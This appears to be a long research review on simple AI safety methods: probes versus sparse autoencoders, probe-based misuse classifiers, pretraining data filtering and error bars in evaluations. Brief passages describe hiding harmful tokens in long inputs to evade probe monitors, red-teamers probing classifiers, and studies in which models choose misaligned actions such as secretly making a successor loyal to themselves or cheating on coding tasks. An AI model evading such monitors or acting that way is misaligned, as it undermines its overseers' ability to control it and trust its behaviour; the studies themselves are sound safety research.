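In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published a similar result on a task closer to safety. Two of them had also co-written the 113-dataset study, so the two results are not fully independent. But this team had built Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs that most of these comparisons used, and had little to gain from finding that its own tool did worse.

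The task was to tell from a model's activations whether a user meant harm. The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. The team tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other sources, including harmless requests that looked harmful and requests reworded in ways not seen in training. They expected ordinary probes to do better on familiar data and SAE probes to do better on the unfamiliar set.

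The ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both test sets. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, an SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar set, where it was supposed to have an advantage. In case the SAEs had seen too little conversation, the team trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the SAE was losing some of the relevant information.

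These results don't show why the probe outperformed the SAE. The model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the SAE could be working properly while the probe combines hundreds of small clues. Or the model may represent the concept and the SAE failed to learn it. The team decided that either way SAEs were unlikely to transform the field, and deprioritized basic research on them. It based this decision on several negative results from different groups. It said that it might return to the subject, and guessed that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

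### Concepts, steering and plain instructions

One of those other results came from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford benchmark that compared about a dozen methods for recognising a concept in a text and for steering a model to bring the concept into its answers. A language model wrote 144 short training examples for each of 500 concepts per layer tested, at a cost of less than a cent per concept. A language model then graded the steered answers from 0 to 2, and an answer had to be fluent, relevant and on the concept to score well.

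| Method | Recognising a concept (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

On recognition, the two plain methods scored 0.94 and SAEs scored 0.695, but this gap overstates how bad the SAEs were. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the feature, instead of trusting its label, the SAE score rose to 0.917. The SAEs usually contained the right feature, but under a poor label. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Texts written to order evidently contain a lot of giveaway words, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how well any of these methods would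 recognise something subtle.

The methods ranked differently on steering. Difference in means did better than the SAE, which did better than the trained probe, even though the probe was excellent at recognition. Telling the model what to write about worked far better than all three. If simplicity is what counts, that instruction should have been everyone's baseline from the start. But instructions don't work for everything, since telling a model to ignore any sign that it is being tested would draw its attention to the possibility.

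A later result is more favourable to SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled SAE features using the tags people give their questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. These features steered the model about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting. The procedure keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the result shows that an SAE has some very good features, but not whether it has one for the concept you need. The procedure also depends on labelled examples, which SAEs were meant to make unnecessary.

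### What a random dictionary can score

Korznikov and colleagues tested the measurements that had made SAEs look successful by training SAEs with part of the network held at or near its random starting values. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, training could adjust each direction, but only within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has found the model's own concepts, these constrained versions should score badly.

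The random baselines did nearly as well as normal SAEs. On interpretability, which measures how often a language model can predict from a feature's description whether a text will activate the feature, they scored 0.87 against 0.90. On probing with a few features, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. The dictionaries for the smaller of the two models had 73,728 entries, and with that many directions, some will match almost any concept by chance.

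The version that came closest still let the directions move by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for some learning. When the directions could not move at all, one type of SAE reproduced only 58% of the variation in the activations, down from 85%, so ordinary training clearly achieves something. In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation, which would normally pass for a good result, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all common ones. People had hoped that SAEs would reveal rare and unexpected dangers, but this kind of training seems most likely to miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism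 of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict on the idea.

### The case for SAEs as tools of discovery

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the harmful-intent experiment did not test what SAEs are for. Even if an SAE decomposed every activation perfectly into concepts a person could understand, a classifier limited to 20 of those concepts might still lose to one that used all the activations, because harmful intent can appear in more than 20 ways. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. Marks thought that hypothesis was worth testing, but it could be false even if SAEs worked very well.

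Marks proposed a different test, in which somebody reads the feature labels and decides which features the classifier may use. His example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. With an SAE, a researcher can find the gender features and switch them off. An ordinary probe doesn't help unless the researcher has data in which gender doesn't predict profession. This is a good argument, but the evidence for it weakened when deleting the gendered words from the biographies turned out to work well too. Marks acknowledged that this made him less confident. Kantamneni and colleagues had also tried something like his test, with a language model choosing the features. Dropping the irrelevant ones improved the scores by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets, much less than SAE probes lost on unfamiliar data.

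Nanda replied to Marks that more than one experiment had changed his mind. Several attempts to use SAEs for practical tasks had failed, the successes looked niche, and if SAEs were as good as people hoped, finding a use for them should not be so hard. He agreed that their best applications so far were in discovery. Tom McGrath, another participant in the exchange, thought discovery was the whole point of SAEs, because only a method that works without labels can teach us something we didn't already suspect.

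The comparisons offer some support for this. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests was a feature for question marks. The harmless requests included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe could have scored well by detecting question marks, and the team doubts it would have noticed the problem with probes alone. It fixed the data before the comparison, so the SAE had helped improve the data on which the probe won.

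Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one SAE feature kept disagreeing with the official labels, and it was often right. They then showed that an ordinary probe could expose the same errors. In another dataset, text written by AI tended to end in a full stop, and when they ran a probe over 2.8 million tokens, they saw that it responded to punctuation. They count this as a draw. That seems to undervalue SAEs a little, because in both cases they found the problem with the SAE and then confirmed it with the probe, and it is much easier to find a problem with a plain method once you know it's there.

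Marks now describes SAEs as a fancy way of clustering activations, useful for a first look at a model or a dataset. He also argued that a probe that only classifies doesn't explain anything about the model, so when it beats an SAE at detecting harm, the result shows that the task didn't require understanding the model. That counts against reading these results as a triumph for simple interpretability.

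### One figure in a larger paper

A researcher who commented on the post by Smith and colleagues had already found part of this in 2023, when their group at a training programme for alignment researchers compared several simple methods for finding directions in activations. Trained probes classified very well but mostly picked up accidental patterns, and their directions were useless for steering. The difference in means worked well for both classification and steering. Two years later, AxBench found much the same result.

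The 2023 comparison appeared only as one figure in a long paper about controlling models through their activations. The commenter thought, in hindsight, that publishing it as a separate paper might have helped. The group had not included SAEs because they were only just emerging, partly through Hoagy Cunningham's work at the same programme.

The resources required can't explain why nobody ran the full comparison until 2025. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a large processor to train each SAE for a small model, and a probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples and hardly any computing. This gives some support to the complaint that people neglect a plain method in favour of a deeper-looking one even when the plain one is very easy to try. Incentives probably played a part too, since a table of known methods makes an unimpressive paper. But researchers didn't dislike probes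 in general, as contrast-consistent search, a probe that needs no labels, got plenty of attention. They put their effort into SAEs because they hoped to do something that ordinary probes can't, and then went a long time without checking whether SAEs were any better at the tasks probes can do. The comparisons had a fast effect once they were run. AxBench appeared in January 2025 and the study of 113 datasets in February, and DeepMind changed direction in March.

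### Probes in production

By January 2026 Google had put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses, to catch people asking for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues describe the research behind this. A probe is attractive here because it uses activations the model computes anyway, so checking a request costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read it.

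The plain probe scores every token (a word or word fragment) and averages the scores, which works for short requests but fails for long ones. If someone hides 100 harmful tokens in 900,000 tokens of ordinary computer code, the harmful part makes up only one nine-thousandth of the average. In tests of about this length, the plain probe missed 99% of the attacks. An obvious fix, taking the highest value of a running average, cut the misses to under 2% but raised false alarms on long harmless inputs from 0.5% to almost 14%.

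The design the team selected for further experiments first passes the activations through a small neural network. It then slides a ten-token window along the text, gives more weight to the relevant tokens within it, and takes the highest-scoring window. It missed 3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on about 1% of long harmless inputs. The weighting comes from a probe that Kantamneni and colleagues built as a fairer baseline for evaluating SAEs. Within a year, this part of a negative result was being used in the research that informed Google's product.

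| Classifier | Weighted test error |
|---|---|
| Plain linear probe | 6.18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% |

The error rate weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks because nearly all requests are harmless, so the plain probe's figure looks tolerable despite the attacks it missed. In the best arrangement, the probe classified the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash handled only the doubtful ones. This had a lower error rate than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap.

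Anthropic arrived at nearly the same arrangement in the same month. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that screens for requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the work on probes, had co-written one of the two SAE papers of 2023.

A linear probe scores every conversation as the model writes its answer. If the score gets too high, a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores with roughly equal weight. The two classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so together they do better than either alone. Anthropic tried the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second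 classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about a fortieth of the compute Anthropic had needed when a language model read every conversation in full. Paid testers spent some 1,700 hours trying to get past it and found one serious weakness, a lower rate than for any of the three earlier systems in the study.

Anthropic's probe still uses the 2016 formula, a weighted sum passed through a logistic function, with three additions. It takes input from all the model's layers instead of one. Training averages its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word can't trigger it. Training also gives most weight to the positions where the probe's harm score is highest, because a conversation that ends in harmful content may begin with several harmless paragraphs that the probe shouldn't learn to flag. When Cunningham and colleagues left out the averaging or the weighting,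 or used fewer layers, the probe missed more harmful answers.

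## Removing dangerous text before training: simple to state, expensive to test

The classifiers that Google and Anthropic run alongside their models can block a dangerous answer, but the knowledge needed to write it stays in the model. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network so that anyone can run and retrain it. Whoever downloads one can leave out the classifier, and a little further training usually stops the model from refusing. An obvious alternative, called pretraining data filtering, is to remove text about the dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. Few researchers had published a test of this on dangerous knowledge before the summer of 2025.

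### Toxic text, 2019 to 2023

Filtering was not new. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists the filters used for 17 well-known language models, starting with BERT in 2018. Developers had filtered the text for quality for all 17 models, but for toxicity, such as insults, threats and obscenity, for only four. Early safety experiments with filtering also targeted toxicity, and they gave people several reasons to doubt the method.

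In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on ordinary web pages, then trained others on the same pages minus the most toxic ones. They gave each model the beginnings of toxic texts, let it continue each one 25 times, and counted how often at least one continuation was toxic. The rate was 87% for the ordinary model, 63% after removing 15% of the pages, and 41% after removing 78%. Using a second model to reject the ordinary model's toxic continuations lowered the rate to 31%. This needed no retraining, whereas each new model took about five days to train on 128 of Google's processors.

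Filtering also made models worse at handling African-American English and harmless text that mentions minorities, because toxicity classifiers tend to give both high scores. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports similar damage from other detoxification methods and attributes it to biased examples in the classifiers' training data.

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tried a cleverer filter in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021). They wrote a few hateful sentences and used an existing language model to estimate how likely each one was to follow a given web page. They removed the page if any of the sentences was too likely. Models trained on the remaining pages wrote less toxic text but did slightly worse on standard tests. Human readers judged only 9% of the pages flagged for removal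 to be harmful and 83% to be harmless. Ngo and colleagues noted that retraining a leading model from scratch could be prohibitively expensive, so they also tried training an existing model further on the filtered text.

Longpre and colleagues then trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each and found that removing toxic text made models less toxic but worse at general tasks, while removing low-quality text made them better at those tasks but more toxic. Two years later, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reported that a model whose pretraining data was 10% toxic was easier to detoxify afterwards than one trained only on clean data.

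Someone who knew this literature could reasonably have concluded that filtering was expensive and imprecise, and that it might backfire. But all of these experiments were about how a model talks. A model doesn't need special facts to be rude and can learn rudeness from almost any text. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing those might work. The researchers who eventually tested removing them offered this distinction as a guess, after their results differed from those on toxicity.

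### Deep Ignorance

The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026; first posted in August 2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds and studies open models, with colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They wanted a model that knew little of the biology relevant to weapons but was otherwise normal. They measured its knowledge of that biology with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous knowledge. The exam comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

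The filter had two stages. A language model extracted key terms from those papers to make a list of about 6,000. A program then searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two matches, which was about 92% of the total, without running a neural network on them. In the second stage, a small text classifier identified which of the remaining documents were really about the subject. A page telling people to cover their coughs might match the list because it mentions pathogens, but the classifier would let it through. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

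The researchers compared a strong and a weak filter, and a word search did nearly all of the filtering in both. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the list catches, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining and uses the classifier only in a final training stage on higher-quality text, where it removed about 5% of documents, compared with 9% for the strong filter.

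O'Brien and colleagues then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens and used some documents twice for the filtered models to make up the total, so the models differed only in their data.

The first version of *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the exam, when random guessing should score 25%. The unfiltered model scored about 50%, so that score might have reflected little knowledge of biology. The researchers made two stricter versions of the exam. One drops the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the other has the model rate each possible answer without seeing the rest. On the second, the filtered models scored about the same as chance.

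They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when the text concerns the unwanted subject. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did better when the options were not shown together. The difference was larger when the researchers trained the finished models further. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of training on the unwanted subject. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Circuit breaking quickly wore off even when the extra training text was Wikipedia articles.

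The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, though EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* article about the project mentions that the strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad academic exam. They were surprised that removing so much harmless text did so little damage and concluded that filtering too little was a more common worry than filtering too much.

I would not read "about as well as chance" as the result to expect elsewhere.

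The search terms came from the same papers as the exam questions, so the filter fitted the exam unusually well. A developer worried about a real weapon has no equivalent set of papers to draw on. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. They argue that good text on a dangerous subject would be harder to get than computing time, and note that WMDP's exams and datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

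A more basic limit is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models on them with and without the summary. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but they came close to the unfiltered model when given it, because they could still understand the facts that filtering had removed.

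The researchers also tried a more elaborate idea, that giving models false beliefs might work better than leaving them ignorant. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers with errors and added these versions to the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models guess.

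### Two companies, two answers

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on data that included text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one on data with that text removed. Filtering lowered accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the margin above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science, prose and code did not drop significantly.

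Here too, a more complex method didn't help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written instruction did best when the team compared classifiers on documents written for the purpose, slightly ahead of a much smaller model trained on labelled examples. Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the team ran the small model on everything and used Sonnet to check what it flagged. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained with no filter. The small classifier alone worked best. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents they had used to compare the classifiers.

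OpenAI's evidence, by contrast, suggested that filtering had little effect. It had just released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, after filtering hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two did about equally well. They concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins".

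This conflicts with *Deep Ignorance* less than it seems to. If 100 documents state a fact and a developer deletes 50 of them, the model still reads the fact 50 times. Wallace and colleagues mainly tested the effect of removing some of the text on a subject, and they compared two models that may have differed in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of it and changed nothing else. OpenAI's result is a good reason not to assume that a partial filter has any effect, but it is weak evidence about a thorough one.

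### Why nobody had published the test

Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining and filtering work, called the question "intuitive yet understudied". He has also said that filtering, like chain-of-thought monitoring, is a simple and imperfect method that many people ruled out too early.

EleutherAI's own explanation starts with cost. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) puts a training run of about this size at 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. At an assumed $2 an hour, each run costs $40,000, and a comparison needs at least two. Researchers can't save much by using a tiny model, because it has little dangerous knowledge to lose. Even Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, which left little room for a filter to show an effect.

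Research on post-training avoids this expense. A group can download a finished model, change its behavior and have results within days. Inoculation prompting, a small change to the examples used in later training, can be tested the same way. So it isn't surprising that most work on dangerous knowledge tried to remove it from finished models, even though such methods kept failing when somebody trained the model again.

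Cost can't explain why AI companies published so little, since $40,000 is a trivial sum for them. EleutherAI thinks they kept quiet to protect trade secrets and avoid copyright lawsuits. The first version of *Deep Ignorance* cites several company documents that mention filtering out harmful content, but none gives details of what the company removed, how much, or whether it worked. OpenAI took its filter for gpt-oss from GPT-4o, a model it had released in 2024, so at least one company was using the method before anyone had published a good test of it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies neglected an idea or used it without saying so.

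There was also less reason to try filtering earlier. WMDP, the exam both O'Brien's and Chen's teams used, dates only from 2024. In 2025, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that a new model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training obtain such weapons. Three groups then published filtering results in the same month, which suggests that circumstances had changed for all of them.

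This history fits Wentworth's selection effect better than the other one set out at the start. The neglected method, filtering, took a lot of resources to test, and the discouraging work on toxicity gave people a respectable reason not to spend them. There is little sign that anyone rejected filtering for being too simple.

### What models read about AI

Developers could also filter text based on what it teaches a model about itself. The web contains many stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them may learn that AI assistants behave this way, a possibility known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Chen and colleagues suggested filtering out some of this material, and so did a reader of O'Brien's forum post about *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien replied that he was already studying how much of it there was.

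The result was the study by Tice and colleagues, which O'Brien co-wrote. They trained four models of the same size as before. They trained the first on ordinary data. For the second, they used a word list to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining documents. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

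The researchers then described situations to each model and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI itself. Some questions came from articles and had matching synthetic documents, while others came from textbooks and had none.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
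|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Adding examples is also easier, because a developer doesn't have to find every bad document. The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the model hadn't just memorised answers. Some of the improvement lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the examples only in the last tenth of training, which makes the method much cheaper to try. General ability fell by at most four percentage points.

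But a model that chooses well between two written options may still behave badly over a long task. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested how far the effect extended. The team, led by Tomek Korbak, another co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on the documents about well-behaved AI and another on those about badly behaved AI. A third copy was trained on neither. The team then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems, without any safety training.

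On the questions from the original study, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on text about good AI and the one trained on text about bad AI behaved about equally well, and both did as well as or better than the third. On tasks the models had to carry out, such as coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, all three had similar average scores.

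OpenAI lists several reasons why this result may not be conclusive. It trained its models on about 340 million tokens of these documents, roughly a sixteenth of what Tice and colleagues used, and only after pretraining. Different documents might also work better. But the result does show that a large effect on a multiple-choice test can disappear in the situations people care about.

It also complicates the case for removing text about misaligned AI. In several of OpenAI's tests, the model that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour. Tice and colleagues had seen a hint of this when, after post-training, their model with the bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Both teams mention the earlier finding about toxic text, and suspect that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has seen it. If that is right,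 filtering makes more sense for facts a model shouldn't know than for examples of behaviour it should learn to avoid.

### Second thoughts about protection

Anthropic has become less keen on filtering as a defence against weapons misuse. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, said that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had fairly small effects, and that broader filtering had mixed effects. He thought a filter strong enough to make a model unhelpful for making such weapons would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that scientists would lose a useful tool. He also expected models to rely less on memory as they got better at looking things up. Anthropic preferred its classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a way past them.

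O'Brien replied that outsiders needed more detail to judge this, such as how sophisticated the filters were and whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted text with harmless biology. His team had found that replacing the text this way prevented most of the damage to ordinary biological knowledge. Wei's argument also depends on the company controlling access to the model. It makes sense for Claude, but a developer who publishes a model's weights can't make anyone run a classifier.

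Some forum readers worried instead that a clever enough model would work out the missing facts from general science. The available evidence on model size is more encouraging. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens about medicine, instead of whole documents, becomes more effective as models grow. At 1.8 billion parameters, filtering multiplied the computing needed to learn about medicine by 7,000. But that is a small model, and the leading ones reason far better.

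Filtering also removes the knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers who need the virology. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason and describes a more complicated method, developed with the research company AE Studio. The researchers add a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject and train only that group on text about it. Afterwards they can delete the group or keep it for trusted users. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering. The more complicated method is also more flexible, because one training run can produce versions with different knowledge, while filtering needs a separate run for each version. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

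By the autumn of 2026, O'Brien worried that he had made filtering sound too promising. He still thought the experiments showed that it prevents learning, but he wished the paper had put more emphasis on how little this protects an open-weight model, which people can retrain or supply with the missing information. A footnote in *Deep Ignorance* had argued that a model with a search tool would add little, because a person could use the same tool directly. That had seemed reasonable to him when most people used AI as a chatbot. A year later, AI agents were running his experiments day and night, and they helped him enormously even though he already knew how to code. He no longer believed that a person with access to the same information would gain little from the model. He thought that developers of open models had barely begun to invest in filtering, and that they had neglected the harder research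 needed to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge that someone gives it.

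## Error bars on evaluation results: known for a century, adopted unevenly

An error bar shows how far off a test score might be through chance alone. Adding one takes a line of arithmetic on results the researcher already has, whereas testing a pretraining filter requires training at least two models from scratch. Other sciences routinely report error bars, and one of the formulas that specialists now recommend for AI tests dates from 1927. Yet most papers that introduce a test for language models have omitted error bars.

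### Two models and 200 questions

Suppose model A answers 124 of 200 test questions correctly and model B answers 114, so they score 62% and 57%. If we only care about these 200 questions, A won. But the questions usually stand in for a much larger set that somebody could have asked, and a different 200 would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one such set to the next. For a share p of correct answers on n questions, it is

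SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error is 3.4 points for A and 3.5 for B. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so A's runs from about 55% to 69% and B's from 50% to 64%. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times, intervals made this way should contain the true value 95% of the time.

To compare the models as if they had taken separate tests, we square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. The 5-point gap then has a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval from about −5 to +15, so B could easily be the better model.

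That calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 110 | 14 |
| A wrong | 4 | 72 |

On 182 questions the models did equally well, so all the evidence about which is better comes from the other 18. In a paired comparison, each question counts as +1 if only A got it right, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The average is still 5 points, but its standard error is only 2.1, and the interval runs from about 1 to 9. An exact test gives a consistent result (p ≈ 0.03). If the models were equally good, each of the 18 questions would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. Getting the same precision from separate tests would take about 1,100 questions per model.

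Pairing helps because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If exactly one of the two models had been right on 70 questions, A on 40 and B on 30, their scores would still have been 62% and 57%, but the paired standard error would have been 4.2 points. A reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart, so someone with the question-by-question results has to publish the paired comparison.

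### Miller's recommendations

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic set out these methods for people who test language models, presenting them as borrowings from other sciences. He illustrates them with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon scores 2.5 points higher on a mathematics test, while Dreadnought scores 3.1 points higher on a coding test and 2.7 points higher on a multilingual mathematics test. With paired comparisons, only Galleon's lead is distinguishable from chance, though most people would read the results as two to one for Dreadnought. The coding test has just 164 questions, and the multilingual test has 250, each in ten languages.

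The multilingual test is an example of clustering. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so 2,500 answers contain much less information than 2,500 unrelated ones. The usual formula treats the answers as unrelated. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that adds a term for how closely answers within a group agree. On results from Anthropic's models, the correction nearly doubled the standard error for the multilingual test and tripled it for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The AutoGPT monitor's test had a similar problem because it reused its handwritten outputs.

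He also separates two sources of noise, the choice of questions and the randomness in a model's answers. Asking each question several times reduces only the second. In his example, asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. He warns against making the model less random just to get steadier scores, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the overall noise.

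The last recommendation is to work out beforehand how small a difference a test could detect, which statisticians call power analysis. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time takes 969 questions, and he recommends that new tests have at least 1,000. He seems to have made an arithmetic error. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so the variance of the difference should be 1/12, not 1/9, which lowers the answer to about 730. His inputs were only illustrative, and either figure is far more than many tests have. In his example, a test with 198 questions and one answer to each can reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points. A and B were easier to separate because they disagreed so rarely.

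### When the usual formula is too narrow

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked how well this approximation works with few results. They simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they had set, then counted how often the 95% intervals contained it. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often.

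The formula fails most obviously at the extremes. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the standard error, as if the test had proved the model perfect. The interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 runs from 84% to 100% for the same result. This matters for safety tests, where the hoped-for result is often zero. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 trials, the usual formula gives 0% with no margin of error, while Wilson's interval extends up to 3.7%.

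Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian interval that starts with every accuracy equally likely and updates on the model's answers. Both take a few lines of code. For small tests with clustered questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage.

For model A, which was tested on 200 questions, the correction makes little difference. Wilson's interval is 55.1% to 68.4%, and the usual formula gives 55.3% to 68.7%. But the hardest and most realistic tests are often smaller, because experts have to write or label them. One collection of 510 labelled legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million, and a mathematics competition popular with developers has 15 problems.

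### How many papers do it

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) screened 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 445 that introduced a benchmark, or standard test, for language models. Only 16% of these used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure is approximate, because the 29 expert reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper. The review covers 2018 to 2024 for three machine learning conferences and 2020 to 2024 for three language conferences. Miller's paper came out in November 2024, so the figure describes the field before his advice could have had any effect.

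An earlier survey, *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024), found a slightly higher share. It assessed 2,054 papers from 2021 to mid-2024 that cited the GPT-3 or GPT-4 reports. Of the 1,164 that claimed to beat all previous results, 25% supported the claim with statistical tests. The share fell by about five percentage points between 2023 and the first half of 2024, while the number of papers grew sharply. A different review had found 23% about three years before de Wynter's.

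The two surveys looked at different kinds of paper, so the gap between 16% and 25% doesn't show a trend. Neither suggests that the habit was spreading by itself. There seems to be no comparable count for papers written since, and people who campaign for better statistics were still quoting the 16% in September 2026. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the ICLR conference that year, describes the techniques as available but their adoption as "uneven".

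### What the companies print

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, looked at the charts that AI developers publish. He was glad to see more error bars than before, though many charts still had none. The bars almost always extended one standard error each way, and most weren't clearly labeled. Anthropic described some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which means recalculating the score on many random redraws of the data, but did not say what the bars showed. The only report he found that used 95% confidence intervals as error bars was from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

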